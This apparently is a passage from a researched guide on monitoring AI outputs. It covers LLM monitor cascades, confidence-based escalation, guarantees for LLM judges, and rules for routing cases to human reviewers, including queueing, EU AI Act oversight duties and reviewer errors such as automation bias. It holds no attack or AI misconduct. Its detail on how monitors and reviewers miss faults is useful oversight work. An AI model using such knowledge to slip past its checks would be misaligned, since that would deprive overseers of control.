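Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds for Google's probes, both chosen on separate validation data. When the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. It could also beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost. But the error bars are wide, and most of the settings tested can't be reliably ranked.

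Sending more prompts to the language model increased the error beyond a certain point. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which costs more than Flash, was a worse second stage at every level of spending. Developers should therefore test whether the second-stage model is better on the cases it will receive, rather than assume it is because it costs more.

### When confidence is informative

The second rule uses stage one's confidence in its verdicts. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. If stage one is calibrated, staff can use costs to set the confidence level below which it passes a case on. If a wrong verdict costs 50 times as much as a second check, and stage two is always right, it is worth passing on any verdict with less than 98% confidence.

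A calibrated model can still be useless for choosing which cases to escalate. If it is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong verdicts. Its confidence also needs to be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones, a property called discrimination. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If a model discriminates well but is poorly calibrated, staff need labelled examples to find a suitable confidence threshold for escalation.

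Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested this at the education organisation Khan Academy. The data came from 1,200 conversations in which students explained their reasoning about mathematics problems to a chatbot. In each of 2,100 decisions, a model had to judge whether a student had shown a particular kind of understanding. Three experts had rated each case, and their majority view counted as correct.

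A small model made each decision and then stated its confidence from 0 to 100. If its confidence fell below a threshold, the cascade used the decision of a larger model from the same company. Burleigh chose the cheapest threshold that kept the cascade's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, within 0.02 of the larger model's. No threshold met this condition for the Gemini models, so Burleigh used the one that came closest.

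| Small and large model | AUROC of small model | Decisions passed on | Cost saving | Kappa, large model alone | Kappa, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 7% | 76% | 0.819 | 0.802 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 47% | 49% | 0.770 | 0.763 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pro | 0.678 | 13% | 81% | 0.810 | 0.783 |

Claude Haiku cost $1.64 per 1,000 decisions and Opus cost $9.49. The cascade ran Haiku on all 2,100 decisions and sent 139 of them to Opus, so it cost about $2.27 per 1,000, or 76% less than using Opus for everything.

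The Gemini cascade saved the most money but was the only one with a clear loss of quality. The small Gemini model gave only three different confidence values, all close to 100, although it was wrong about 10% of the time, so the cascade had little basis for choosing which decisions to send to the stronger model. The cascade still agreed with the experts more than the small model alone did (0.783 against 0.740).

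GPT-5.4 nano was less confident than its accuracy justified, so the cascade passed nearly half of its decisions to the stronger model and lost much of the possible saving. The loss of agreement in the Claude and GPT cascades was too small to distinguish from chance, but the confidence interval for Claude includes losses of up to 0.039.

The escalated decisions were hard for the large models too. On these, Claude Haiku's kappa was 0.21 and Opus's was 0.47, far below Opus's overall kappa of 0.819. Haiku's confidence was much less informative when the experts had disagreed, with an AUROC of 0.620 compared with 0.876 when they were unanimous. The study covered only seven scoring criteria, all with substantial agreement among experts, so confidence may be a poorer guide to which decisions to escalate when the policy is vaguer.

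Escalation doesn't help if the stronger model is no better on the cases it receives. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) reports this result for a set of factual questions where both models lacked the relevant knowledge. The paper also tests whether confidence signals do better than judging a question's difficulty from its wording alone, a comparison that, according to the paper, earlier work on cascades left out. A signal that does no better adds nothing to a simpler rule that sorts questions by their wording.

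Adding more stages helps only under similar conditions. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, chose cascades from a pool of eight models and tested them on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate on average than the best choice of a single model. In simulations with highly informative confidence scores, allowing more than two models improved accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. The gain depended on whether a low score identified cases that the current model would get wrong and a later one would get right. If all the models tend to fail on the same cases, escalating those cases adds checks without correcting them.

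### Guaranteeing agreement with people

A threshold that worked on past cases may have done so partly by luck. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to allow for this, using LLM judges that choose the better of two answers. The user sets a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and the method works as follows:

1. People label a calibration set, typically of about 500 cases.
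2. A program starts with a very high confidence threshold and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it.
3. From this count it calculates an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement.
4. It lowers the threshold in steps, and stops before the bound exceeds the permitted 10%.
5. In use, the judge decides only the cases above the final threshold. The rest go to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and the last judge abstains if it is not confident enough.

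For example, suppose 200 calibration cases are above a threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%. The 90% upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate is about 8.8%, so the threshold is acceptable. If a lower threshold admits 240 cases with 20 disagreements, the observed rate is 8.3% but the upper bound is about 11%, so that threshold is not acceptable.

Jung and colleagues repeated the procedure 1,000 times on each of several datasets, with different calibration cases each time. On summaries of online posts, the cascade reached the 90% target in 90.8% of runs, consistent with the 90% success rate the method guarantees. GPT-4 alone, with its threshold chosen from the observed rate rather than the upper bound, reached it in only 47.5% of runs.

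The tradeoff was that the judges decided only 55.7% of the cases. On conversations with chatbots, they decided 63.2% with a target of 85%, and GPT-4 made only 17.5% of those decisions. The cases on which the judges abstained were also harder for people, who agreed with the majority view 82% of the time on those cases, compared with 90% on the rest.

To estimate confidence, the researchers prompted each judge several times with examples of different people's preferences and measured how consistent its choices were. This was better calibrated than asking the judge how confident it was, but with five prompts per case, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once. With one prompt, it cost about a third less than GPT-4 and still reached the 85% target in 90.3% of runs.

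The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so a new model or a new group of users can invalidate it. Researchers tested one such change by calibrating the judges on answers from some chatbots and using them on answers from others. The cascade still met its targets more than 90% of the time, though it decided slightly fewer cases. This is encouraging evidence about one kind of change, but it does not extend the guarantee.

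Later studies have changed different parts of the method:

- **Better confidence estimates.** *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trained a separate estimator of confidence. Using it in the same kind of cascade met the agreement target more often on all four datasets tested.
- **Fewer abstentions.** *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation before giving up on them. It decides more cases than a single mode would, and still limits the error rate among accepted verdicts.
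- **More than two options.** *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the guarantee to choices among several answers. It first draws up a shortlist that probably contains the answer people prefer, and then chooses from it or abstains.
- **Sets of answers.** *Conformal Cascade* (2026) does without a confidence threshold. Each model produces a set of possible answers, sized to include the right one at a chosen rate. The cascade accepts an answer if it is the only one in the set, and otherwise passes the question on.

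A guarantee of overall agreement would be of little use at the invented service because faults are rare. A judge that approved every answer would agree with careful reviewers 99.9% of the time and catch no faults. Staff would need a guarantee about the share of faults the judge misses. Calibrating it would require many known faults, which a random sample of 500 answers would not supply.

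## When should a case go to a person, and what happens while it waits?

In many cascades the last check is a person, and staff need a rule for passing cases on. A complete rule has five parts. The trigger is the condition that sends a case to a person. The recipient is the person who gets it, with a stand-in for when they are away. The deadline is how long the recipient has to decide. The recipient's powers are what they can do without asking anyone else, such as withholding an answer or switching off a feature. The default is what happens to the output if nobody decides in time.

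OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts, described earlier, has most of these parts. An organisation that copied it would also have to decide what happens if nobody responds to an alert, and the cautious choice is an automatic pause.

Vaguer rules are harder to enforce. In *Transparency and content moderation*, OpenAI says it aims to review user reports "as quickly as possible", which doesn't define when a review is late. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of ways to put responsible AI principles into practice. It found many tools for detecting or documenting problems, but few that linked a live warning to a person accountable for acting on it.

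### Choosing a trigger

The table gives six possible triggers, with an example of how each could work at the invented service and how it could fail.

| Trigger | A case it sends to a person | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | An answer about a drug overdose | A wrong dose of a common painkiller, in an answer that looks routine |
| Uncertainty | An answer that the monitor rates as 50% likely to be faulty | A faulty answer that the monitor confidently passes |
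| Disagreement | An answer that one monitor flags and another clears | A wrong dose that both monitors learned from the same source |
| Novelty | The first questions about a newly approved drug | A familiar question whose correct answer changed last week |
| Irreversibility | An AI agent's request to delete a user's records | Advice that leads the user to do something irreversible |
| A user's appeal | An answer that the user disputes | A wrong answer that the user believes |

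A severity trigger depends heavily on where staff set the threshold. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack in Canada. Human reviewers banned the account but did not refer it to the police. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI explained that it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. A lower threshold might have brought in the police, though nobody knows whether that would have prevented the attack. OpenAI would also have reported more people who were planning nothing.

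A model's uncertainty is a useful trigger for escalation only if its confidence predicts its accuracy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) had small language models answer each question 20 times and used agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence. This worked fairly well on two sets of mathematics problems. On medical exam questions, accuracy barely varied with agreement until all 20 answers matched, and even then the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A rule that escalated only questions with some disagreement would have missed those unanimous errors. Larger models may be more accurate, but staff would still need to test whether agreement predicts accuracy on their own questions.

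Escalating every disagreement between two checks can send people far too many cases if one check is deliberately set to flag answers on weak evidence. In the two-stage cascade described earlier, stage two clears 4,955 of the 5,090 answers that stage one flags each day. Sending all 4,955 to people would take ten times the review budget and uncover about ten faults. Disagreement makes more sense as a trigger when the two monitors are similarly accurate.

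Appeals are particularly useful for finding false alarms, because people usually notice when a service refuses an answer or closes their account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that people can appeal enforcement decisions and that the company reviews the appeals. But an appeal comes after the decision has affected someone, so a service also needs triggers that work earlier.

### When asking a person is worth the cost

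A model's uncertainty is not enough to justify escalation, because the person may be no better at the decision. Research on "learning to defer" compares the two. A case should go to a person if:

L_person + c < L_model

L_person and L_model are the expected losses from the person's decision and the model's decision, and c is the cost of asking the person. An expected loss is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do.

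Suppose a wrong decision about an answer costs $200 and a review costs $5. If the model is wrong in 10% of similar cases, letting it decide costs an average of $20 per case. If a reviewer is wrong in 4% of them, using the reviewer costs an average of $13, made up of $8 for errors and $5 for the review, so the case should go to the reviewer. If the reviewer is wrong in 8% of them, the total is $21 and the model should decide. At these invented costs, a review is worthwhile only if the reviewer's error rate is more than 2.5 percentage points below the model's.

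Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the term "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly*. In their example, a model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, but if the doctor is even worse at it, the model should make the decision despite its uncertainty. An older approach, rejection learning, gives the model a fixed penalty for every case it passes on. Madras and colleagues proved that this is a special case of learning to defer, in which the person's expected loss is always the same. They tested their method with simulated decision-makers who were accurate, biased or inconsistent, and found that it could make the combined system more accurate and less biased.

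Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss of the whole system as:

L = E[(1 − r) × model's loss + r × person's loss]

Here r is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the model decides, E means the average over all cases, and the person's loss can include a penalty for asking. If every mistake is equally bad and there is no penalty for asking, the best rule is to send the person every case where they are at least as likely to be right as the model.

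Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the deferral rule together, by treating "pass this to a person" as one more answer the model can give. This lets the model specialise in cases that people find hard. In one of their examples, a simple model can't classify both of two groups well, and an expert can classify the larger group perfectly. If trained alone, the model would compromise and probably do badly on both, but training it with the deferral rule means it can learn the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

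That solution gives most of the work to the expert. The invented service can have people review only one answer in 200, so the penalty for asking a person has to rise as reviewers get busier.

### How long cases wait

A standard formula gives the average time from a flag to a decision:

average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

If capacity and arrivals are in cases a day, the result is in days. The invented service can review 500 cases a day.

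| Flags a day | Share of capacity used | Average time to clear a case |
|---|---|---|
| 135 (the cascade) | 27% | 4 minutes |
| 450 | 90% | 29 minutes |
| 490 | 98% | 2.4 hours |
| 1,089 (a single monitor at the medium threshold) | 218% | None, as the backlog grows by 589 a day |

Delays rise steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. Going from 450 to 490 flags a day adds 9% to the work but makes the average time five times as long. At 1,089 flags a day, 4,123 cases are waiting after a week, and a new case will wait more than eight days if staff take cases in the order they arrive.

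The formula assumes that flags arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times vary randomly around an average of 2.9 minutes (specifically, that they follow an exponential distribution). It also treats the staff as a single reviewer who works around the clock, takes cases in order and does nothing else. More realistic assumptions usually mean longer delays:

- **Several reviewers.** If ten people each review 50 cases a day, a single review takes 29 minutes on average, so the total can't average less than that. At 450 flags a day, it is about 48 minutes.
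- **Office hours.** If staff work one eight-hour shift, flags that arrive outside it wait an average of eight hours before anyone is there to read them.
- **Bursts.** If an outdated dosage table produces 300 extra flags at once, staff need about 20 hours to clear them while the usual 135 a day keep arriving.

### Adjusting the rule to the queue

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) explains why fixed thresholds work poorly when workloads vary. Social media companies often send a post to reviewers if its risk score falls between two thresholds. On a busy day this creates a long queue. On a quiet day the system still makes mistakes on posts just outside the range, even though reviewers have time to spare.

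One method sends a post to a human reviewer only if the benefit outweighs the delay to other posts. The benefit is avoiding the harm expected if the automated decision stood for as long as people would see the post. The method estimates the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, it did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

Saketos and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. Their rule passes a question to an expert if the expected penalty for the model's error exceeds the penalty for a review plus the penalty for the extra delay it would cause. In their main experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.25 for a review. Without a queue, the rule would pass on any question the model had less than a 75% chance of getting right. With delay included, that threshold is never above 69%, and it falls as the queue grows.

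The system can estimate the model's accuracy only from questions that experts answer, so an early overestimate could lead to the selective-labels problem described earlier. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate until there is enough evidence for a higher one. On the medical questions, a rule that treated agreement as accuracy led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as their best method. These experiments assume that experts are always right.

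*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that gives each person or model its own long-run workload limit and learns what each is good at while assigning the work. The method in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for changes in people's performance as their workload builds up, and sets both a minimum and a maximum workload.

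Staff at the invented service could get some of the benefit without any of these methods by raising the monitor's threshold when the queue is long and lowering it when reviewers have spare time.

### Holding an answer or correcting it later

While a case waits, the service can hold the answer back, or release it and send a correction if a reviewer finds a fault. Holding all 135 answers flagged by the cascade would stop about 85 faulty ones and delay about 50 sound ones. This is worthwhile if the harm that remains after correcting a faulty answer is, on average, more than 0.6 times the harm of delaying a sound one. The single monitor flags 1,089 answers, of which 999 are sound, so the remaining harm would have to be more than 11 times the harm of a delay. In practice, the backlog would keep growing, and many of those sound answers would end up being refused.

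Holding an answer until a person has reviewed it makes sense when an error could quickly cause serious harm that is hard to reverse, such as a wrong dose, a mistaken payment or a deleted file. The answer can be released while it waits for review if there would still be time to fix an error, such as a wrong date for a tax return due in three months. The service must then be able to reach the user, and the user must see the correction before acting on the answer.

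Late corrections often work better for social media than for chatbots. A harmful post may keep gaining readers, so removing it after an hour can still prevent most of the harm. An AI answer usually has one reader, who may act on it immediately.

Sometimes the delay is dangerous too. If a parent asks what to do after their child swallows bleach, neither a faulty answer nor a 29-minute wait is acceptable. The service can immediately show a message that staff wrote in advance, including the emergency services number, while a reviewer checks the model's answer.

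### A complete rule for the invented service

The service could use one rule for answers that might cause serious, irreversible harm and another for everything else.

| | Answers about medicine, self-harm or emergencies | All other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The cascade flags the answer, or a user disputes it | The same |
| Recipient | The clinician on duty, then a second clinician on call | The general reviewer on duty, then the shift manager |
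| Deadline | 15 minutes | 24 hours |
| Powers | Release, rewrite or withhold the answer, contact the user, and stop the service answering similar questions | Correct or withdraw the answer, contact the user, and pass the case to a clinician |
| While the case waits | The service holds the answer and shows a prepared safety message. If the user has already read the answer, the service sends a warning | The user can read the answer, with a note that staff are checking it |
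| Default at the deadline | The service withholds the answer, directs the user to a pharmacist or emergency services, and alerts the manager | The service withdraws the answer and tells the user that nobody has confirmed it |

The deadline has to be realistic for the size of the queue. Under the formula's assumptions, if staff took all 135 cases in order, about three a day (2%) would take more than 15 minutes. At 450 flags a day, 59% would miss the deadline, so more cases would get the default than a reviewer's decision. Staff could avoid much of this by always taking urgent cases first. Clinicians would also need to be on duty at night, or users with urgent questions would routinely get the default.

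### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with the people who oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. The consolidated text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

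- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people by their faces at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

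Article 14 covers overseers' knowledge and powers in more detail than the other parts of an escalation rule. It requires measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but doesn't specify which outputs people must review or how quickly. An organisation could give its overseers a stop button and still have no plan for handling a flag raised at night.

Overseers may also lack the information they need. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examine recruitment systems built on another company's language model. If that company doesn't share enough technical information, the organisation using the system may struggle to oversee it meaningfully.

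As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed it. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I.

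The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that one standard for high-risk systems was published that month and the rest were still in development.

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments, and none of them changes the wording of Article 14. However, the Commission can now limit the article's requirements for some products if other EU laws provide equivalent protection. Most high-risk systems in use before the new dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

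## How reliable are human reviewers?

People who review escalated cases can also make mistakes. At the invented service, the cascade sends reviewers 135 flagged answers a day, of which about 85 are faulty. If reviewers miss 30% of the faulty answers, they catch about 60 and approve the other 25, which then go out. Researchers have studied several causes of such errors, some of which probably affect random samples more than escalated cases.

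### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it independently. Researchers described it first in aviation and later in medicine. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), traced it to limited attention. People are especially likely to skip their own check when they have a lot to think about.

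*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

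*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

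In a trial of doctors using ChatGPT's advice, those given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice had been altered to include errors in three cases. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with altered advice. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, they lowered reasoning scores on those cases by about 23 percentage points. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether doctors do worse with bad advice than with none.

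In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied a task closer to reviewing a monitor's verdicts. They had 410 online workers label quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five workers labelled each quote. Without help, a majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested, compared with 81–87% when they could see the suggestions. With suggestions, the workers felt more confident but were no faster.

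Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of human labels to grade GPT-4. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the workers had seen its suggestions before labelling, although GPT-4's own labels were the same. An organisation that asks staff to confirm a monitor's verdicts could overestimate the monitor's accuracy in the same way. However, the themes were open to interpretation, and the workers were not experts.

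Experts doing their normal work may be less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that suited their work, and the studies that found the bias under similar conditions had much weaker evidence. Many of the others used online workers who had no stake in the result.

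*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that compared notes written by doctors with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, which is evidence against wholesale copying from the chatbot. This result doesn't show how well the doctors would have caught a wrong suggestion.

### The low-prevalence effect

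People miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images somewhat like airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff had 20 people search for tools among other objects and replicated the finding that people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Half of the participants could press a key to correct their previous answer, and in this group the effect largely disappeared. Many of the misses had therefore been hasty key presses by people who had noticed the target. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that this would explain misses in radiology, where people spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. They also cited a 2003 radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy.

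*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, 14 radiologists read 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without that had been slipped into a hospital's normal screening. The added cases raised the share with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% missed in the clinic, and all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. The two settings differed in other ways too, so rarity may not account for the whole difference.

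The effect may be stronger for even rarer targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), Mitroff and Biggs analysed data from a game in which players search baggage for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

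| Study | Missed when targets were more common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 7% (targets in 50% of images) | 30% (1%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% (50%) | 31% (2%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% (50%) | 10% (2%) |
| Evans and colleagues | 12% (50%) | 30% (about 1%) |
| Mitroff and Biggs | 8% (each item above 1%) | 73% (each item below 0.15%) |

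*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, especially if they learned after every decision whether they had been right. Their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not change consistently. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that weak results went unpublished, and few studies tested targets that appeared less than 1% of the time. People may also miss rare targets because their minds wander. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses of rare targets to this.

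All this evidence comes from visual search, which is a different task from checking an answer against a written policy. When people classify items one at a time without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people broadened a category as its members became rarer. Reviewers who rarely see a serious fault might similarly start to count minor flaws as faults.

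### Escalated cases and random samples

At the invented service, 63% of escalated answers are faulty, compared with one in 1,000 in a random sample. If the low-prevalence effect applies to text, reviewers should miss a larger share of the faults in the random sample than among the escalated answers. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested people who review AI answers.

Suppose reviewers miss 12% of faults among escalated answers, as the radiologists did in the laboratory, and 30% in the random sample, as they did in the clinic. They would catch about 75 of the 85 escalated faults. They would find 10 or 11 of the 15 faults in a month's random sample of 15,000 answers, so they would estimate the fault rate at 0.07% instead of 0.1%.

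If reviewers missed faults as often as the players missed the rarest items, they would find four of the 15. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 0.007% to 0.07% and exclude the true rate, because it accounts for sampling error but not for faults that reviewers miss.

Counting sound answers as faults can matter just as much as missing real ones. If reviewers make this mistake on one sound answer in 1,000, they add about 15 false faults to the month's sample, which doubles the estimate. Among the 50 sound answers that the cascade escalates each day, the same error rate would produce one false fault every 20 days.

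### Alert fatigue

People who see too many warnings tend to respond to fewer of them. Hospitals have long seen this with prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that doctors at two large medical centres overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. Opioids were the most common source of these alerts, and their override rate had reached 89.7% by 2013, according to an analysis of 342,338 alerts in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015).

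Overriding an alert is often the right decision. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts on average. Reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. Many opioid alerts concerned side effects such as an upset stomach rather than true allergies. But doctors who get used to dismissing alerts may also dismiss the ones that matter.

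*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. On review, 92% were clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria. The new version produced 75% fewer alerts, and staff accepted it more readily.

At the invented service, false alarms make up almost the same share of the single monitor's flags at its medium threshold, but only 37% of the cascade's. A cascade may therefore help reviewers stay attentive as well as reduce their workload. However, the hospital evidence concerns doctors who were interrupted during other work, not staff whose job is to review flags.

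### Disagreement between reviewers

Even attentive reviewers may disagree, as did the psychiatrists who rated AI answers in the study by Jafari and colleagues. High agreement can also be misleading when most outputs are sound. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently judged 60 test cases from an application built on a language model. They agreed on 83.3%, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.359. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement.

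The overall agreement rate is more misleading when faults are rarer. If two reviewers at the invented service each marked 0.1% of a random sample as faulty but never marked the same answer, they would still agree on 99.8% of answers. To find out whether reviewers share a standard, managers should look at the answers that at least one reviewer marked as faulty.

Clear criteria seem to help reviewers agree. In the review of overridden alerts, raters who judged whether an override was appropriate had kappas of 0.79 to 0.97. At least some of them could refer to published guidelines, which reviewers of chatbot answers often lack.

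### Do people and AI do better together?

Adding a person to an AI system does not always improve its decisions. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either one when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Combining them also worked less well for making decisions, which includes judging an output, than for creating content.

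In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to use either their usual resources alone or those resources plus a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

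Later results are more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance, and other work suggesting larger gains when doctors have training in AI or a workflow designed for collaboration. These studies used older models. As models improve, overruling them may make the result worse on more tasks.

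At the invented service, automatically blocking all 135 escalated answers would stop 85 faulty answers and 50 sound ones. Suppose reviewers decide instead, and they make errors at the same rates as the radiologists in the clinic, missing 30% of the faulty answers and rejecting 20% of the sound ones. They would stop about 60 faulty answers and 10 sound ones. Their decisions would be right in 74% of cases, compared with 63% for automatic blocking, but they would release about 25 faulty answers. Whether review is better than automatic blocking depends on how much harm a faulty answer does compared with withholding a sound one.

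### Ben Green's critique of human oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people are generally unable to do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a questionable algorithm because a person will check it, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

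Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. Under this proposal, the public could review and approve the justification before the agency adopts the system.

The 2025 trial in Pakistan supports the first argument. Under the EU's AI Act, overseers are supposed to be aware of automation bias, but the doctors in that trial had been trained to evaluate AI critically and still did worse when its advice was wrong.

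One reply is that people's performance varies too much for such a general conclusion. Experts seem less prone to automation bias in their own work, and some changes to how they work make them more accurate. Another reply is that imperfect review can still be useful. Reviewers who catch 60 of 85 faults prevent harm, and removing them would not improve the model.

These replies weaken the first argument more than the second. If managers know that reviewers miss 30% of faults, they can consider that when deciding whether to offer medical answers at all. Managers who have never measured the miss rate may treat having a reviewer as proof that the service is safe, the false reassurance that Green describes.

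### Planting known cases

Airports can measure what screeners miss. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must do more training.

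Planted cases can also improve detection. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, people found 68.0% of rare targets without planted cases and 75.6% with them. The benefit seems to come from making targets appear more common, but it depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. When people looked for two letters and the planted cases contained only one of them, they became no better at finding the other.

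If the invented service added 25 known faults to 475 randomly chosen answers each day, faults would make up about 5% of what reviewers read. After a month, staff could use the 750 planted cases to estimate the miss rate to within about three percentage points. If reviewers had caught 70% of them, staff could divide the number of real faults found by 0.7 to account for those missed. This works only if real faults are about as hard to spot as planted ones. Planted cases are least likely to help with faults nobody has thought of, and finding those is one of the main reasons to take a random sample.

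Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven remedies, and the only one that helped, short bursts of common targets with feedback, also increased false alarms.

### A second reviewer

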